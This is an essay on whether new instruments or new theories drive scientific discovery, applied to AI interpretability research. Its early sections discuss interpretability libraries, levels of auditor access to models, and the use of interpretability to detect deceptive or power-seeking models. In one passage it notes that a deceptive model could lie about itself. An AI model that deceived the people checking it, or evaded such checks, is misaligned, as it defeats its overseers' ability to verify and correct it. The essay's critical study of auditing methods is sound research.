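# Instrument-driven discovery in the history of science as a precedent for AI safety research

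## The argument from instruments and the AI research it is applied to

Historians and philosophers of science disagree over whether a field studies what is important according to its theories or what it has the tools to study. In the usual textbook account, a scientist has an idea and then finds equipment to test it. In a rival account, the equipment comes first. Someone grinds a better lens, or works out how to photograph a crystal with X-rays, and discovers things nobody had asked about, which scientists then develop theories to explain. The best-known advocate of this account is the physicist Freeman Dyson, who held that new tools had started most scientific revolutions. Some critics think it gets the order backwards.

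Artificial intelligence (AI) safety researchers have a stake in this old dispute because they are building instruments too. They write software for looking inside AI models, and they depend on the companies that own the strongest models for permission to use it on them. If instruments shaped the direction of earlier sciences, today's software and permissions may determine much of what AI safety researchers find and which questions they never ask.

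### Three claims about instruments

An instrument, or tool, is any device, program or technique that lets researchers observe, measure or change something they otherwise could not. Arguments about instruments tend to run three claims together:

- The discovery claim: new instruments, more often than new theories, start major scientific advances.
- The agenda claim: the instruments at hand largely decide which questions a field studies.
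- The trust claim: researchers can believe what an instrument shows or manipulates before a good theory of it exists.

Any of these three claims can be true while the other two are false. The discovery claim alone would hold if a new telescope showed astronomers a moon that nobody had predicted, and years of progress followed, but they still took their questions from theory and refused to believe in the moon until someone had worked out how the lenses bend light. The agenda claim alone would hold if the telescope showed only bright planets, so everyone studied planets, but every real advance came from theorists and nobody trusted a sighting that optics could not explain. The trust claim alone would hold if the astronomers read an inscription on a distant tower through the telescope, walked over to check it, and then believed the telescope without any theory of lenses, but used it only to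 settle questions that theorists had already posed and found nothing new.

The many discoveries biologists have made with the microscope are a decent reason to build more tools, but they give us no reason to believe a tool when its output suggests that a particular AI model is honest.

### The argument from precedent

Written out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. In past sciences, instruments started major advances, set the agenda, or earned belief ahead of theory.
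2. Interpretability software (programs for examining a model's internal workings) and access to models are instruments in the same sense.
3. AI safety research resembles those sciences in the respects that gave instruments their influence.
4. So researchers should expect instruments to have similar effects in AI safety.

The argument has to be made separately for each of the three claims, and it could easily succeed for the agenda claim but fail for the trust claim.

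Whether instruments had these effects (step 1) is a historical question. The evidence consists of case studies, counts of discoveries, and work by sociologists and economists on what scientists do when a tool becomes cheap or easy to get. Philosophers who hold that nobody can read an instrument without a theory also dispute this step. The likeness between software and microscopes (step 2) depends on what the software does. The resemblance between AI safety and older sciences (step 3) is open to obvious doubts because AI models change every few months, companies keep the best ones private, and the object of study is something people made. The conclusion (step 4) can be checked separately by comparing the prediction with what researchers have gone on to study and find in the several years they have had this kind of software.

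### Neural networks and the software for looking inside them

AI safety research tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes two standard worries in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). Misaligned systems could take harmful actions that their makers never intended, and people could misuse models, for example to get help making a biological weapon. Amodei traces both worries to the fact that nobody can explain in much detail why a model does what it does. Asking a model whether it is deceptive is a poor way to find out, because a deceptive model could lie.

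The ignorance comes from the way engineers make these systems. They train a neural network on large amounts of data rather than writing its behaviour line by line. The network learns strategies that, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers."

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron produces a number, its activation, and computes it afresh for every input. The connections between neurons carry numbers too, called weights, which training fixes. To get its activation, a neuron multiplies each activation from the layer before by the weight on that connection and adds up the results. In one common design it then replaces any negative total with zero:

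activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The x's are the earlier activations, the w's are the weights, and b is a constant that the network also learns. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron in an image-recognition network that responds to cars by detecting wheels low in its field of view and windows above them. In an invented example where b is zero, if the wheel neuron has activation 3 and weight 2, and the window neuron has activation 1 and weight 1, the car neuron's activation is 7. Adding a fur neuron with activation 2 and weight −3 lowers this to 1. The weights store what the network has learned, and the activations are its response to the current picture. A large model has billions of weights, and none is labeled with its role.

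Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. An interpretability library is software that lets them record and change the model's internal values while it runs. TransformerLens, a widely known library, can store any activation in a model and lets users add code to edit, remove or replace it. It can now load more than 9,000 freely available language models.

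An example in *NNsight and NDIF* shows what that makes possible. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), who built a rival library called NNsight, give a language model the words "The truth is the." Partway through the computation, the library sets the activations of three neurons in one layer to 10. The rest of the network computes from the altered values, and the model's next word is "lie" where it would otherwise be "truth." The intervention takes three lines of code. It is a proper experiment because the researcher changes one thing, keeps everything else the same, and compares the results.

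A library like this is mostly an instrument in the sense that a microscope is, but a patient programmer could print every activation without it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers who have a network already know every weight in it and can observe it with perfect precision, repeat any experiment exactly, and intervene anywhere, which no biologist can do with a cell. They still don't understand the network, because they don't know which numbers belong together. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the meaningful units, called features, to subatomic particles, which physicists had to posit before they could find them. On this view, the recording software looks more like a workbench than a microscope. The microscope comparison better fits tools that propose which combinations of activations mean something,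 mainly sparse autoencoders.

Libraries can distort what they show, as lenses do. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, explains that TransformerLens had to reimplement each type of model by hand in a uniform format. This introduced numerical mismatches with the original, so researchers were examining a near copy. Such mismatches can produce what scientists call artefacts, results that come from the instrument or the preparation but are mistaken for properties of the thing under study. NNsight runs the original model but leaves each type with its own internal layout, so code for one may not work on another. Dumas wrote another library to combine the original model with a uniform format, and version 3 of TransformerLens now keeps the original weights by default.

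Access to tools matters as well as what the tools do. Neel Nanda wrote TransformerLens after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team and finding that outsiders had very little software for interpretability research. He modelled it on Garcon, Anthropic's internal tool, and wanted newcomers to be able to start with a small model and a free online notebook. In May 2025, Anthropic released a library that partially reconstructs the steps a model takes towards a given output (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Tools also shape teaching. In the Bau Lab's *Prologue* (2026), the computer scientist David Bau explains that his university course begins with techniques students can apply at once and leaves methods needing a larger investment, such as tests of cause and effect, until later. This is a sensible way to teach, and it is also roughly how the agenda claim would work in practice,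 through the training of individual students.

### Levels of access to a model

Researchers can use a library only on a model whose activations they can access. Some developers release models with open weights, which anyone can download, inspect and modify. For other models, the company decides what outsiders may do. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes the kinds of access using terms adapted from software testing. Two terms it uses are fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data, and gradients, which are numbers that show how a small change in an input or a weight would change the result.

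| Level of access | What the researcher gets | Research it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Can send inputs and read outputs | Standard tests, hand-written attempts to provoke bad behaviour |
| Grey-box | Also sees some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | Attacks that use those probabilities as a guide |
| De facto white-box | Can run any process on the model, but cannot copy its weights | Interpretability, fine-tuning, attacks that use gradients |
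| White-box | Full access to weights, activations and gradients | All of the above, plus copying the model |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, source code, training data, results of internal tests | Checking the developer's data and methods |

Outside-the-box access is independent of the others: a researcher might have a company's documents without touching the model, or the reverse.

The access levels are less clearly separated than the table suggests, and sources classify fine-tuning differently. Casper and colleagues say it requires white-box access, real or de facto. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, put fine-tuning on the researcher's own data under grey-box access, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) classifies it as outside-the-box access. So when an evaluator reports "grey-box access," readers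 cannot tell from the label alone which experiments were possible. Charnock and colleagues also add a level below black-box, for evaluators who see nothing until the public does, and treat information and time separately from access to the model.

Outside evaluators are limited by time as well as access. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues reported that these evaluators often had only black-box access, sometimes with the model's written reasoning. Two of them, the UK's AI Security Institute and the non-profit Apollo Research, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. *Frontier AI Auditing*, also from January 2026, reports that some pilots had deeper access, but that access to model internals was "currently highly limited" and depended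 on the developer's discretion.

Permission is closer to telescope time than to an instrument, but it determines which instruments a researcher can use, since interpretability is impossible with black-box access. For the agenda claim, it therefore matters in much the same way as an instrument does. It matters less for the trust claim, because permission to look at a model's activations does not settle whether to believe a tool's interpretation of them.

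### The microscope and the brain scan

AI researchers have used the precedent, most famously in *Zoom In*. Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, open with the discovery claim that many turning points in science came when a new tool showed the world in finer detail. "Microscopes let us see cells, leading to cellular biology," they write, and X-ray crystallography and other techniques "let us see DNA, leading to the molecular revolution." They then make the agenda claim, describing these turning points as "qualitative changes in what the objects of scientific inquiry are." On their account, cell biology was a new kind of inquiry and not just more careful zoology. They wonder whether the study of neural networks has reached a similar, if more modest, transition.

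The list is thin evidence for the discovery claim because it contains only a handful of successes, with no failed instruments or theory-led advances for comparison. Atomic theory was arguably a theory-led advance itself, since chemists argued for atoms from the proportions in which substances combine, long before any instrument could show one. The essay also concedes that the microscope "languished for around fifty years" before Robert Hooke published his drawings.

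Olah and colleagues are more careful about trust. They admit that their field had no agreed way to judge its results. For neurons that seem to detect curves, they offer seven separate arguments rather than asking readers to accept the neurons' meaning on sight. They rotate an image and find that one neuron's activation falls as that of the neuron for the next orientation rises. They also set weights by hand, based on their account of how the detector works, and the result behaves much like the original. These arguments don't need a general theory of neural networks, so they rely on the trust claim, though in a modest form that requires a lot of checking first.

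(A similar phrase, "microscope AI," means something else. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) it refers to training a network on scientific data and then examining the network to learn about the data. There the model is part of the microscope. In *Zoom In* it is the specimen.)

Amodei prefers an analogy with medical imaging. He wants "the analogue of a highly precise and accurate MRI," and eventually a "brain scan" for models, a routine examination that would probably catch most problems, including dishonesty, power-seeking, and vulnerability to jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards). Developers would scan a model, treat it, and scan it again, as a doctor does with a patient. He would "bet strongly" that interpretability will become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years, and he gives Anthropic the goal of reliably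 detecting most model problems by 2027.

This depends much more on the trust claim than the microscope comparison does. A biologist who sees something odd under a microscope can spend years finding out what it is, but a developer who uses a scan to decide whether to release a model has to trust the scan when making the decision, and nobody has a theory of how large models work that could justify that trust. MRI is an awkward precedent because physicists understood the magnetic effect behind it decades before anyone scanned a patient, and doctors could check the images against surgery. Amodei does report a similar check for AI, in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several other teams, some of them using interpretability tools, worked out what was wrong. That is encouraging, but nobody would know the answer in advance for a real hidden flaw, as the first team did in this test.

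Brain imaging also gave critics their best example. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions shown. They had used the standard analysis of the day, which tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results for neural networks. Several popular methods, including sparse autoencoders, produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are random and which have learned nothing. In the paper's own demonstration, a simple classifier uses the activations of a language model with random weights to predict, with some success, whether a film review is favourable. The classifier is using information that was already in the review's words, but a careless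 researcher could report that the model "understands" sentiment.

The proposed remedy is to run the same method on a randomised copy of the network and count only what the trained network adds. For classifiers like this one, the comparison removes some false discoveries and shrinks many of the others. It requires no theory of how models work, just as the astronomers could check their telescope against the tower without a theory of optics. But it catches only one kind of error, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats another as more serious. A trained network often contains several pathways that could each produce the same behaviour alone, so incompatible explanations can fit the measurements equally well. Comparison with a random network does not help researchers choose between them.

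## Dyson's view that new tools start most scientific revolutions

Olah and colleagues open *Zoom In* with microscopes and X-rays, which were already common examples in an older argument among physicists and historians about how scientific revolutions start. In *Imagined Worlds* (1997), Dyson argued that new tools start most of them. He was answering Thomas Kuhn, whose *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) treats scientific revolutions as changes of theory. Dyson thought Kuhn had generalised from a single case, the arrival of quantum mechanics in the 1920s, and had misled a generation of students into expecting a new idea behind every revolution.

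### Seven revolutions against twenty

Dyson divides scientific revolutions into concept-driven ones, which explain old things in a new way, and tool-driven ones, which reveal new things that scientists then have to explain. He counts six major concept-driven revolutions in the last five hundred years, those of Copernicus, Newton, Darwin, Maxwell, Freud and Einstein, and adds quantum mechanics as a seventh. He also counts about twenty tool-driven revolutions, which he considers just as important to science even though the public hardly notices them. By these figures, tools drove roughly three-quarters of the revolutions.

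Dyson repeated the passage in a talk honouring the mathematical physicist George Green, which Rickard reprints in *Tool-driven Scientific Revolutions*. There he declines to give a complete list of the roughly twenty tool-driven revolutions and names only two, Galileo's use of the telescope and the use of X-ray diffraction to work out the structure of large biological molecules. So nobody can check the other eighteen or so, or find out whether he divided tool-driven revolutions more finely than concept-driven ones. Treating all telescopes as one revolution, or splitting quantum mechanics into several, would change the ratio. Dyson also includes Freud, whom few scientists today would put beside Newton, which suggests how much the count depends on his own judgement.

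The historian Derek de Solla Price had argued much the same in the early 1980s, in essays such as *Of Sealing Wax and String* (1984). Price allowed that inspired thinking sometimes changes how scientists in a field see the world, but he thought new technology was much more often the cause. In his account, craftsmen and experimenters learn to do something new, such as grinding a better lens or pumping the air out of a vessel, and then try it on everything within reach. Alessandro Volta's battery of 1800 fits this pattern well. Chemists ran its current through one substance after another, and in 1807 Humphry Davy used it to isolate potassium and sodium for the first time.

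Dyson soon softened his position. In *The Sun, the Genome and the Internet* (1999), he compares Kuhn with the historian Peter Galison, whom he credits with the tool-driven picture, and concludes that "both pictures are true and neither is complete" (reprinted in meinnaturwissenschaftsblog's *kuhn and galison*, 2019). Galison's own view is less one-sided. As Harvard Magazine describes it, theory, experiment and instruments each have their own breaks, which come at different times. Dyson still favoured tools, though. Scientific American's *Chemistry and Biology* summarises his 2012 essay in *Science*, "Is Science Mostly Driven by Ideas or by Tools?", as arguing that tools drive revolutions as much as ideas do, or even more, which is a considerably weaker claim than his earlier three in four.

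Dyson also argued, against Galison, that relativity was a concept-driven revolution. In 1905 Albert Einstein and Henri Poincaré separately arrived at nearly the same theory. Galison had pointed out that both men worked with the technology of synchronised clocks. Einstein examined patents for it in Bern, and Poincaré worked for the French Bureau of Longitude, which needed accurate time signals to make maps. Galison thought that this practical work had merged with physics and philosophy to produce the theory. Dyson reviewed Galison's book in The New York Review of Books in 2003. He judged the two men equal in their grasp of the technology and their love of philosophy, but Poincaré held on to the ether, the invisible medium thought to carry light waves, while Einstein was happy to throw it out. Dyson concluded that ideas had been decisive and that "in this instance at least, Kuhn was right."

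Dyson's comparison of Einstein and Poincaré is a better argument than the count of twenty, because the two men had the same tools and got different results. The clocks can't explain why Einstein went further than Poincaré. They might still explain why both reached relativity in the same year, but the comparison can't test that because it includes nobody who lacked the clocks.

### The telescope

The telescope fits Dyson's definition better than his other example does. Dutch spectacle makers were producing telescopes by 1608. Galileo heard about them the next year, built his own, and improved it until it magnified about twenty times. In January 1610 he pointed it at Jupiter and saw three small stars in a line beside the planet. Over the next few nights their positions changed and a fourth appeared, but all four stayed close to Jupiter as it moved across the sky, so he concluded that they were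 moons.

The telescope led to a measurement of the speed of light, which the spectacle makers had not set out to achieve. Nobody had predicted moons around Jupiter, and their discovery raised new questions, such as how long each moon takes to go round and whether sailors could use the moons as a clock to find their longitude. To answer these questions, astronomers drew up timetables of the moons' eclipses, which turned out to be slightly wrong in a regular way. In 1676 Ole Rømer noticed that the eclipses of the innermost of the four moons then known came late when the Earth was moving away from Jupiter and early when it was approaching. He explained this by supposing that light takes time to travel, about 22 minutes to cross the Earth's orbit (the true figure is nearer 17).

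Other people could easily have made the first discoveries with the telescope. Simon Marius, a German astronomer, recorded Jupiter's moons one day after Galileo did, and within about two years at least four observers had independently seen spots on the Sun. We would expect this if the telescope mattered more than the genius of the person using it.

But the telescope arrived in the middle of a dispute over theory. Copernicus had published his Sun-centred system in 1543, and one objection to it was that a moving Earth would leave its Moon behind. Galileo answered this by finding four moons around Jupiter, which everyone agreed was moving. He also saw Venus go through a full set of phases, which could not happen in the old Earth-centred system. Without Copernicus, astronomers would still have had to explain the new moons, but it's much less clear that a revolution would have followed. Dyson counts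 Copernicus's revolution as concept-driven and Galileo's as tool-driven, although each man's work owed much of its effect to the other's.

### X-ray diffraction

X-ray diffraction began with a theoretical idea. In 1912 the physicist Max von Laue reasoned that if X-rays are very short waves, and if the atoms in a crystal sit in regular rows, then a crystal should scatter X-rays into a pattern, as a finely ruled grating does with light. Walter Friedrich and Paul Knipping tried it and photographed the spots. Lawrence Bragg then worked out how to read them. X-rays bounce off successive layers of atoms, and the reflected waves reinforce each other only when the extra distance travelled to the deeper layer is a whole number of wavelengths:

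nλ = 2d sin θ

Here λ is the wavelength, d the distance between layers, θ the angle at which the rays strike the layers, and n a whole number. The experimenter knows the wavelength, measures the angle, and calculates the spacing. For X-rays of 0.154 nanometres and a strong reflection at 13.1 degrees, whose sine is 0.227, with n equal to 1, the spacing is 0.154 / (2 × 0.227), or about 0.34 nanometres. This is the distance between neighbouring base pairs in DNA.

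One of the new technique's first results surprised chemists, who had thought table salt was made of molecules, each with one sodium atom and one chlorine atom. Bragg found no molecules in it. Each sodium atom had six chlorine neighbours, and vice versa, in a three-dimensional chessboard pattern. The chemist Henry Armstrong was still protesting about this in *Nature* in 1927. Chemists now had to explain what holds such a solid together.

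Dyson's own choice, the structure of DNA, is a worse example. He defines a tool-driven revolution as one that discovers new things that need explaining, but heredity was already known, and biologists already had evidence that DNA carried it. The double helix explained how living things could copy their genes, which makes it look concept-driven. It was also tool-driven, since it raised new questions, such as how a cell reads the sequence. Dyson's two kinds can overlap, so anyone who counts each revolution as only one kind has to decide how to classify cases like this.

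The discovery of DNA's structure also follows the pattern of Einstein and Poincaré. James Watson and Francis Crick took none of the X-ray photographs they relied on. Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling took the best one, and Franklin was working towards the structure herself when Watson and Crick found it first by building models. The photographs seem to explain part of the discovery, but not all of it.

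### Harwit's list of cosmic phenomena

Two chosen cases show only that tool-driven revolutions are possible. The astronomer Martin Harwit tried to be systematic in *Cosmic Discovery* (1981), where he listed 43 kinds of astronomical phenomena, such as pulsars and quasars, and traced how observers first found each one and with what equipment. He concluded that the most important observational discoveries came from large technical innovations, usually soon after the new technique appeared. Many of the discoverers had trained outside astronomy, and some had used equipment built for the military. Gamma-ray bursts are the standard example, since they were first recorded by American satellites built to detect secret nuclear tests.

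The timing of discoveries is the most useful part of Harwit's evidence. If instruments were just a background condition, discoveries should be scattered over an instrument's working life. A cluster in the first few years suggests that the instrument made new observations possible and that astronomers then made the easiest discoveries first. Harwit in effect compares an instrument's early years with its later ones, which most people who count discoveries have not done.

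His list is still biased towards tools, because he counts only phenomena that astronomers can observe. General relativity changed astronomy enormously, but it isn't a phenomenon, so it couldn't appear on the list. Theorists had also predicted some of the phenomena before anyone observed them. Walter Baade and Fritz Zwicky proposed neutron stars in 1934. In 1967 Jocelyn Bell Burnell found the first pulsar, which is a spinning neutron star, using a radio telescope that her group had built to study quasars. The instrument still deserves the credit even though the theory came first, because the prediction didn't lead anyone to the discovery.

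### Counts of Nobel Prizes

Someone else chooses the Nobel Prizes, so a researcher who counts them at least can't pick the cases. In *There Is Nothing So Theoretical as a Good Method*, the psychologist Greenwald (2012) used all 77 awards in physics, chemistry and medicine from 1991 to 2011. He read the official citation and press release for each award and coded it as an award for theory or for method. Two seemed to belong to both, so he counted each as half theory and half method.

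| Field | Theory | Method | Share for method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 2 | 21 | 91% |
| Chemistry | 4 | 22 | 85% |
| Physics | 8 | 20 | 71% |
| All three | 14 | 63 | 82% |

Greenwald had not expected such a lopsided result. He did all the coding himself, so we don't know whether a second reader would have agreed with him. But he published his decision on every award with the text he based it on, so others can check them.

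Greenwald's "method" category covers far more than instruments. It includes the discovery of the tau lepton (a heavy relative of the electron), the isolation of graphene with adhesive tape, and the finding that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. He used only two categories, theory and method, and experimental findings mostly went under method. Of the 20 physics awards in that category, only eight have citations that name a device or a technique: a particle detector, two ways of probing materials with neutrons, laser cooling, laser spectroscopy, two semiconductor inventions, and the CCD, the light sensor used in digital cameras. The other twelve are for a discovery, a detection or some other experimental achievement. If findings are counted separately, physics has eight awards for theory, eight for tools and twelve for findings, so tools no longer lead theory.

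A defender of the count could fairly reply that many of the twelve findings depended on tools. The astronomers who found the accelerating expansion, for example, searched for exploding stars with CCD cameras. Greenwald offers a partial answer, because he also asked whether the winners had created the method they used. He decided that they had in 71% of the method awards, and he treated a method as old unless the press release indicated otherwise. On his figures, about 58% of all the awards went to people who had made a new method, against 18% for theory. But he allowed only three exceptions in physics, which means that peeling graphite with sticky tape counts as a new method.

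Other researchers separate methods from non-methods differently. In *The Rising Dominance of Methods Across Science* (2026), Krauss, Rosenfeld and Bornmann sorted a set of prize-winning papers into the two groups by hand. Their non-methods include the discovery of fullerenes (hollow cages of carbon atoms), giant magnetoresistance (a large change in the electrical resistance of layered metals when a magnet is near), the fractional quantum Hall effect, and Roger Kornberg's pictures of how cells copy genes into RNA. Greenwald coded the prizes for all four as method.

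The total depends heavily on what counts as a tool. *Discovery tools* covers all 533 prize-winning discoveries from 1901 to 2022 and counts as tools only general-purpose techniques and instruments that extend what researchers can observe, measure or analyse. By that definition, 149 discoveries qualify, or 28%. Eight of Greenwald's 28 physics awards were for tools, a similar share at 29%, but with so few awards the match could be luck. The 28% figure mostly shows that the 82% came from counting findings as methods. It doesn't show that most discoveries were theoretical, because the other 384 include both experimental findings and theories.

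Nobel Prizes also favour tool-driven advances over concept-driven ones. Alfred Nobel's will asks for discoveries, inventions and improvements, and the committees have usually waited for experiments to confirm a theory before rewarding it. Makoto Kobayashi and Toshihide Maskawa worked out in 1972 that there should be at least three families of quarks, and received their prize in 2008. Some theorists die during the wait. Of Dyson's seven concept-driven revolutions, a count of Nobel Prizes clearly includes only quantum mechanics. Copernicus, Newton, Darwin and Maxwell all died before the first prize, Freud never won, and Einstein won for work on light and electrons, not for relativity. A count also gives each award the same weight, so a prize for relativity would have counted as much as the prize for the CCD.

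### The growth of methods papers

Krauss, Rosenfeld and Bornmann looked at ordinary science as well as famous discoveries, and asked what share of all papers mainly contribute a new method. They chose ten pairs of journals, each matching a methods journal with a general one in a similar field (the *Journal of Neuroscience Methods* with the *Journal of Neuroscience*, for example). They trained a simple classifier on the titles and abstracts of 180,454 papers from these journals. It learned which words are typical of the methods journals and assigned 93.9% of papers to the correct type of journal.

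They then ran it on 3.1 million papers published between 1980 and 2019. Methods papers rose from about 20% of the literature to about 40%. The rise appeared in every discipline they examined and at every citation level, from the most cited 1% of papers to the least cited 1%, so a few famous techniques can't explain it.

Much of the growth came between 1988 and 1991. Among the most cited papers, the share rose by 3.42 percentage points a year in that period, compared with 0.11 a year before it. Krauss and colleagues credit cheap personal computers, statistical software and the World Wide Web, among other things, though the web can't have contributed much before it opened to the public in 1991. The jump could also be an artefact. Web of Science, their main database, has author abstracts mostly from 1991 onwards, and their sudden appearance might well have affected a classifier that uses abstracts.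 Krauss and colleagues report that fewer than 3% of papers lacked a title, abstract or date and that they excluded these, which would rule out this explanation if the figure is also that low for the 1980s. Their second database, Scopus, is little help in checking this because its coverage is comprehensive only from the mid-1990s.

Even if the doubling is real, it is weak support for Dyson. It shows that scientists now put more of their published effort into methods, and it may mean that they find methods useful. Krauss and colleagues also conclude that the availability of new methods sets the pace of scientific progress, but they counted papers and did not measure progress. A field could publish thousands of methods that nobody outside the original laboratory ever uses.

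### The comparison that the counts leave out

Krauss (2024) goes further in *Redefining the scientific method*. He looked at all Nobel Prize discoveries and other major ones, and argues that all of them required sophisticated methods or instruments. He also found that a quarter of those made since 1900 lacked at least one part of the textbook method of observing, experimenting and testing a hypothesis.

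Even if every major discovery required sophisticated methods, that wouldn't show that tools caused the discoveries, because scientists who discovered nothing used sophisticated methods too. The claim is also hard to disprove because "methods" covers so much. Krauss reports that 6% of discoveries involved no observation, so the methods behind those must have been closer to mathematics or computation than to a telescope. If a theorist's mathematics counts as a tool, no discovery could be evidence that theory matters more than tools.

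To find out whether new tools make discoveries more likely, we need to compare how often people succeed with a new tool and without one. None of the counts includes the people who failed, so we can't calculate these rates from them. Suppose a field has run 1,000 research projects and made 100 major discoveries, 80 of them with a new tool. If 800 of the 1,000 projects used the tool, then its users succeeded 80 times in 800 and everyone else succeeded 20 times in 200. Both rates are 10%, so the tool made no difference to the chance of success, even though 80% of the discoveries used it.

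If only 500 projects used the tool, its users succeeded 16% of the time (80 in 500) and the others 4% of the time (20 in 500), so projects with the tool succeeded four times as often. The list of 100 discoveries is identical in both cases, so nobody could tell the cases apart by studying the discoveries, however carefully they coded them.

Even the fourfold difference might mislead, because the best laboratories tend to get new equipment first. The same 1,000 projects could divide up like this:

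| | With the new tool | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratories | 77 of 350 (22%) | 11 of 50 (22%) |
| Other laboratories | 3 of 150 (2%) | 9 of 450 (2%) |
| All | 80 of 500 (16%) | 20 of 500 (4%) |

The tool has no effect within each group of laboratories, so the whole difference comes from which laboratories had it. To rule out this explanation, researchers would need cases where some laboratories got a tool for reasons unrelated to their quality, such as a price change or a lottery for telescope time.

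Krauss comes closest to answering this problem in *Predictable serendipity* (2026), which covers more than 750 major discoveries. About one in six involved a reported stroke of luck. Krauss argues that most of this luck came from the first use of a powerful new tool. For example, researchers discovered cells with an improved microscope, X-rays with a discharge tube, and a planet outside the solar system with a new spectrograph. He says such discoveries come soon after the tool is introduced, and that other researchers with the same tool could have made them.

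These are good points, and they fit the discoveries of Jupiter's moons and sunspots. If several people find the same thing as soon as they have the same device, the device probably had a lot to do with it, and it becomes harder to give one brilliant laboratory all the credit. The planet is a more complicated case. In 1995 Michel Mayor and Didier Queloz announced a planet about half as heavy as Jupiter that circled its star, 51 Pegasi, every four days. Geoffrey Marcy and Paul Butler soon confirmed it with their own equipment, as Krauss would predict, and then found two more planets in measurements they had been collecting for years. They had been in no hurry to search that data because Jupiter takes twelve years to circle the Sun, and they had not expected a giant planet to orbit so much faster. They had the tool and even some of the evidence, but their assumption about planets delayed them.

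Gravitational waves, which are ripples in space, are an even harder case for Krauss's argument. The LIGO observatory in the United States first detected them in September 2015, within days of its upgraded detectors being ready, and any competent team with the same detectors could have done it. The discovery therefore passes both of his tests, yet few would say that the instrument started it. General relativity had implied a century earlier that such waves exist, and physicists spent decades and a great deal of money on an instrument designed to find them. A discovery can quickly follow a new tool because the tool revealed something unforeseen, or because scientists already knew from theory what to build and where to look, so speed alone doesn't show whether the tool started it.

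Greenwald recognizes this more than his headline figure suggests. When he re-examined the awards he had coded as method, he found that theory had often guided the work. Physicists had designed detectors for particles that theorists had already proposed, such as the neutrino, and had used theory to decide whether they had detected one. (He includes the 1994 physics prize among these, apparently by mistake, since it was for using neutrons to study materials.) Even a wrong theory can guide the design of instruments. Albert Michelson, who won the physics prize in 1907, built some of his finest optical instruments partly to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, and they were good enough to show that there was no such motion. Greenwald also found many cases in which a new method produced data nobody had imagined, which theorists then had to explain. He concluded that methods and theories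 contribute to each other, and said that he could not conceive of research without theory.

New instruments have clearly started some major advances, and Harwit's dates suggest that this happened often in astronomy. Dyson's claim that they do so more often than theories is much shakier, because the count depends on how a researcher codes experimental findings and whether they credit the instrument or the theory when the instrument was built to test that theory. AI safety researchers have no equivalent of general relativity to tell them what deception looks like inside a model. If their instruments lead to discoveries, these will probably be more like the unexpected ones Galileo made with his telescope than LIGO's detection of something theory had predicted, so researchers should not count on finding the particular thing they were looking for.

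## Galison's view that instruments, experiments and theories change at different times

Peter Galison, who works in Harvard's physics and history of science departments, argues that breaks in instruments, experiments and theories happen at different times. He calls this intercalation, a word geologists use for layers that lie between other layers. He thinks any of the three can be ahead at a given time, so he doesn't share the tools-first view that Dyson credited to him. If he is right, the claim that instruments drive discovery is true of only some periods, and counting revolutions can't settle it for science as a whole.

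### A wall with staggered joints

*History, Philosophy, and the Central Metaphor* (Galison, 1988) starts from two older pictures of science. The logical positivists, a movement of philosophers centred on Vienna in the 1920s, wanted to base all knowledge on simple reports of experience, such as where a pointer stands on a dial. In their view, science was a growing stock of observations organised by theories, and scientists could replace a theory without losing any observations. In the 1950s and 1960s, critics including Kuhn argued the reverse. They held that every observation already assumes some theory, so a change of theory also changes the observations and breaks the continuity of the whole science.

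Positivists and their critics could disagree about whose work mattered in the same episode. Anders Ångström measured the wavelengths of light that hydrogen gives off, Johann Balmer found a formula that fitted them, and Niels Bohr explained the formula with his model of the atom. The positivist Carl Hempel saw this as the normal route from facts to theory. Imre Lakatos, one of the critics, thought physics would hardly have been delayed without Balmer, because theorists would have derived his results anyway.

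Galison thinks both camps wrongly assumed that one part of science always supports the rest. He draws instruments, experiments and theories as separate rows of bricks with staggered joints, so that when one changes abruptly, another usually continues unbroken. *Trading Zone*, an excerpt from his book *Image and Logic* (1997), gives a practical reason to expect this. When theorists propose something radical, experimenters test it with the instruments they trust most, because nobody would know how to interpret a surprising result from an untried instrument.

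Galison's main example is quantum mechanics. It overturned physical theory in the mid-1920s, but experimenters went on measuring spectra, heat capacities and the radiation from hot bodies much as before. Bloor (1991), reviewing an earlier book by Galison, picks out another example, the search for gyromagnetic effects (such as the slight twist of an iron bar when it is magnetised). Physicists continued that search through years of radical change in theory.

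Instruments, experiments and theories each have a row in Galison's drawing, and any of them can move ahead of the others for a while. In the 1980s experimenters discovered ceramics that carry current without resistance at temperatures that theory had seemed to rule out, and theorists had almost nothing useful to say about the result. In the same decade string theorists, who treat particles as tiny vibrating strings, worked closely with mathematicians and had no clear prospect of testing their ideas by experiment. Galison shuffled the order of the rows so that nobody would think he was putting technology at the bottom, where the positivists had put observation.

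Galison also gives theorists more independence than a "tools first" view would. A theorist can't add a particle just to please an experimenter, because the change may break the conservation of charge or produce probabilities that make no sense. Theorists came to accept black holes partly because they could vary their assumptions about matter enormously and still get black holes. So theorists may believe in something before any instrument has shown it, and experimenters may trust an instrument whose results theorists can't yet explain.

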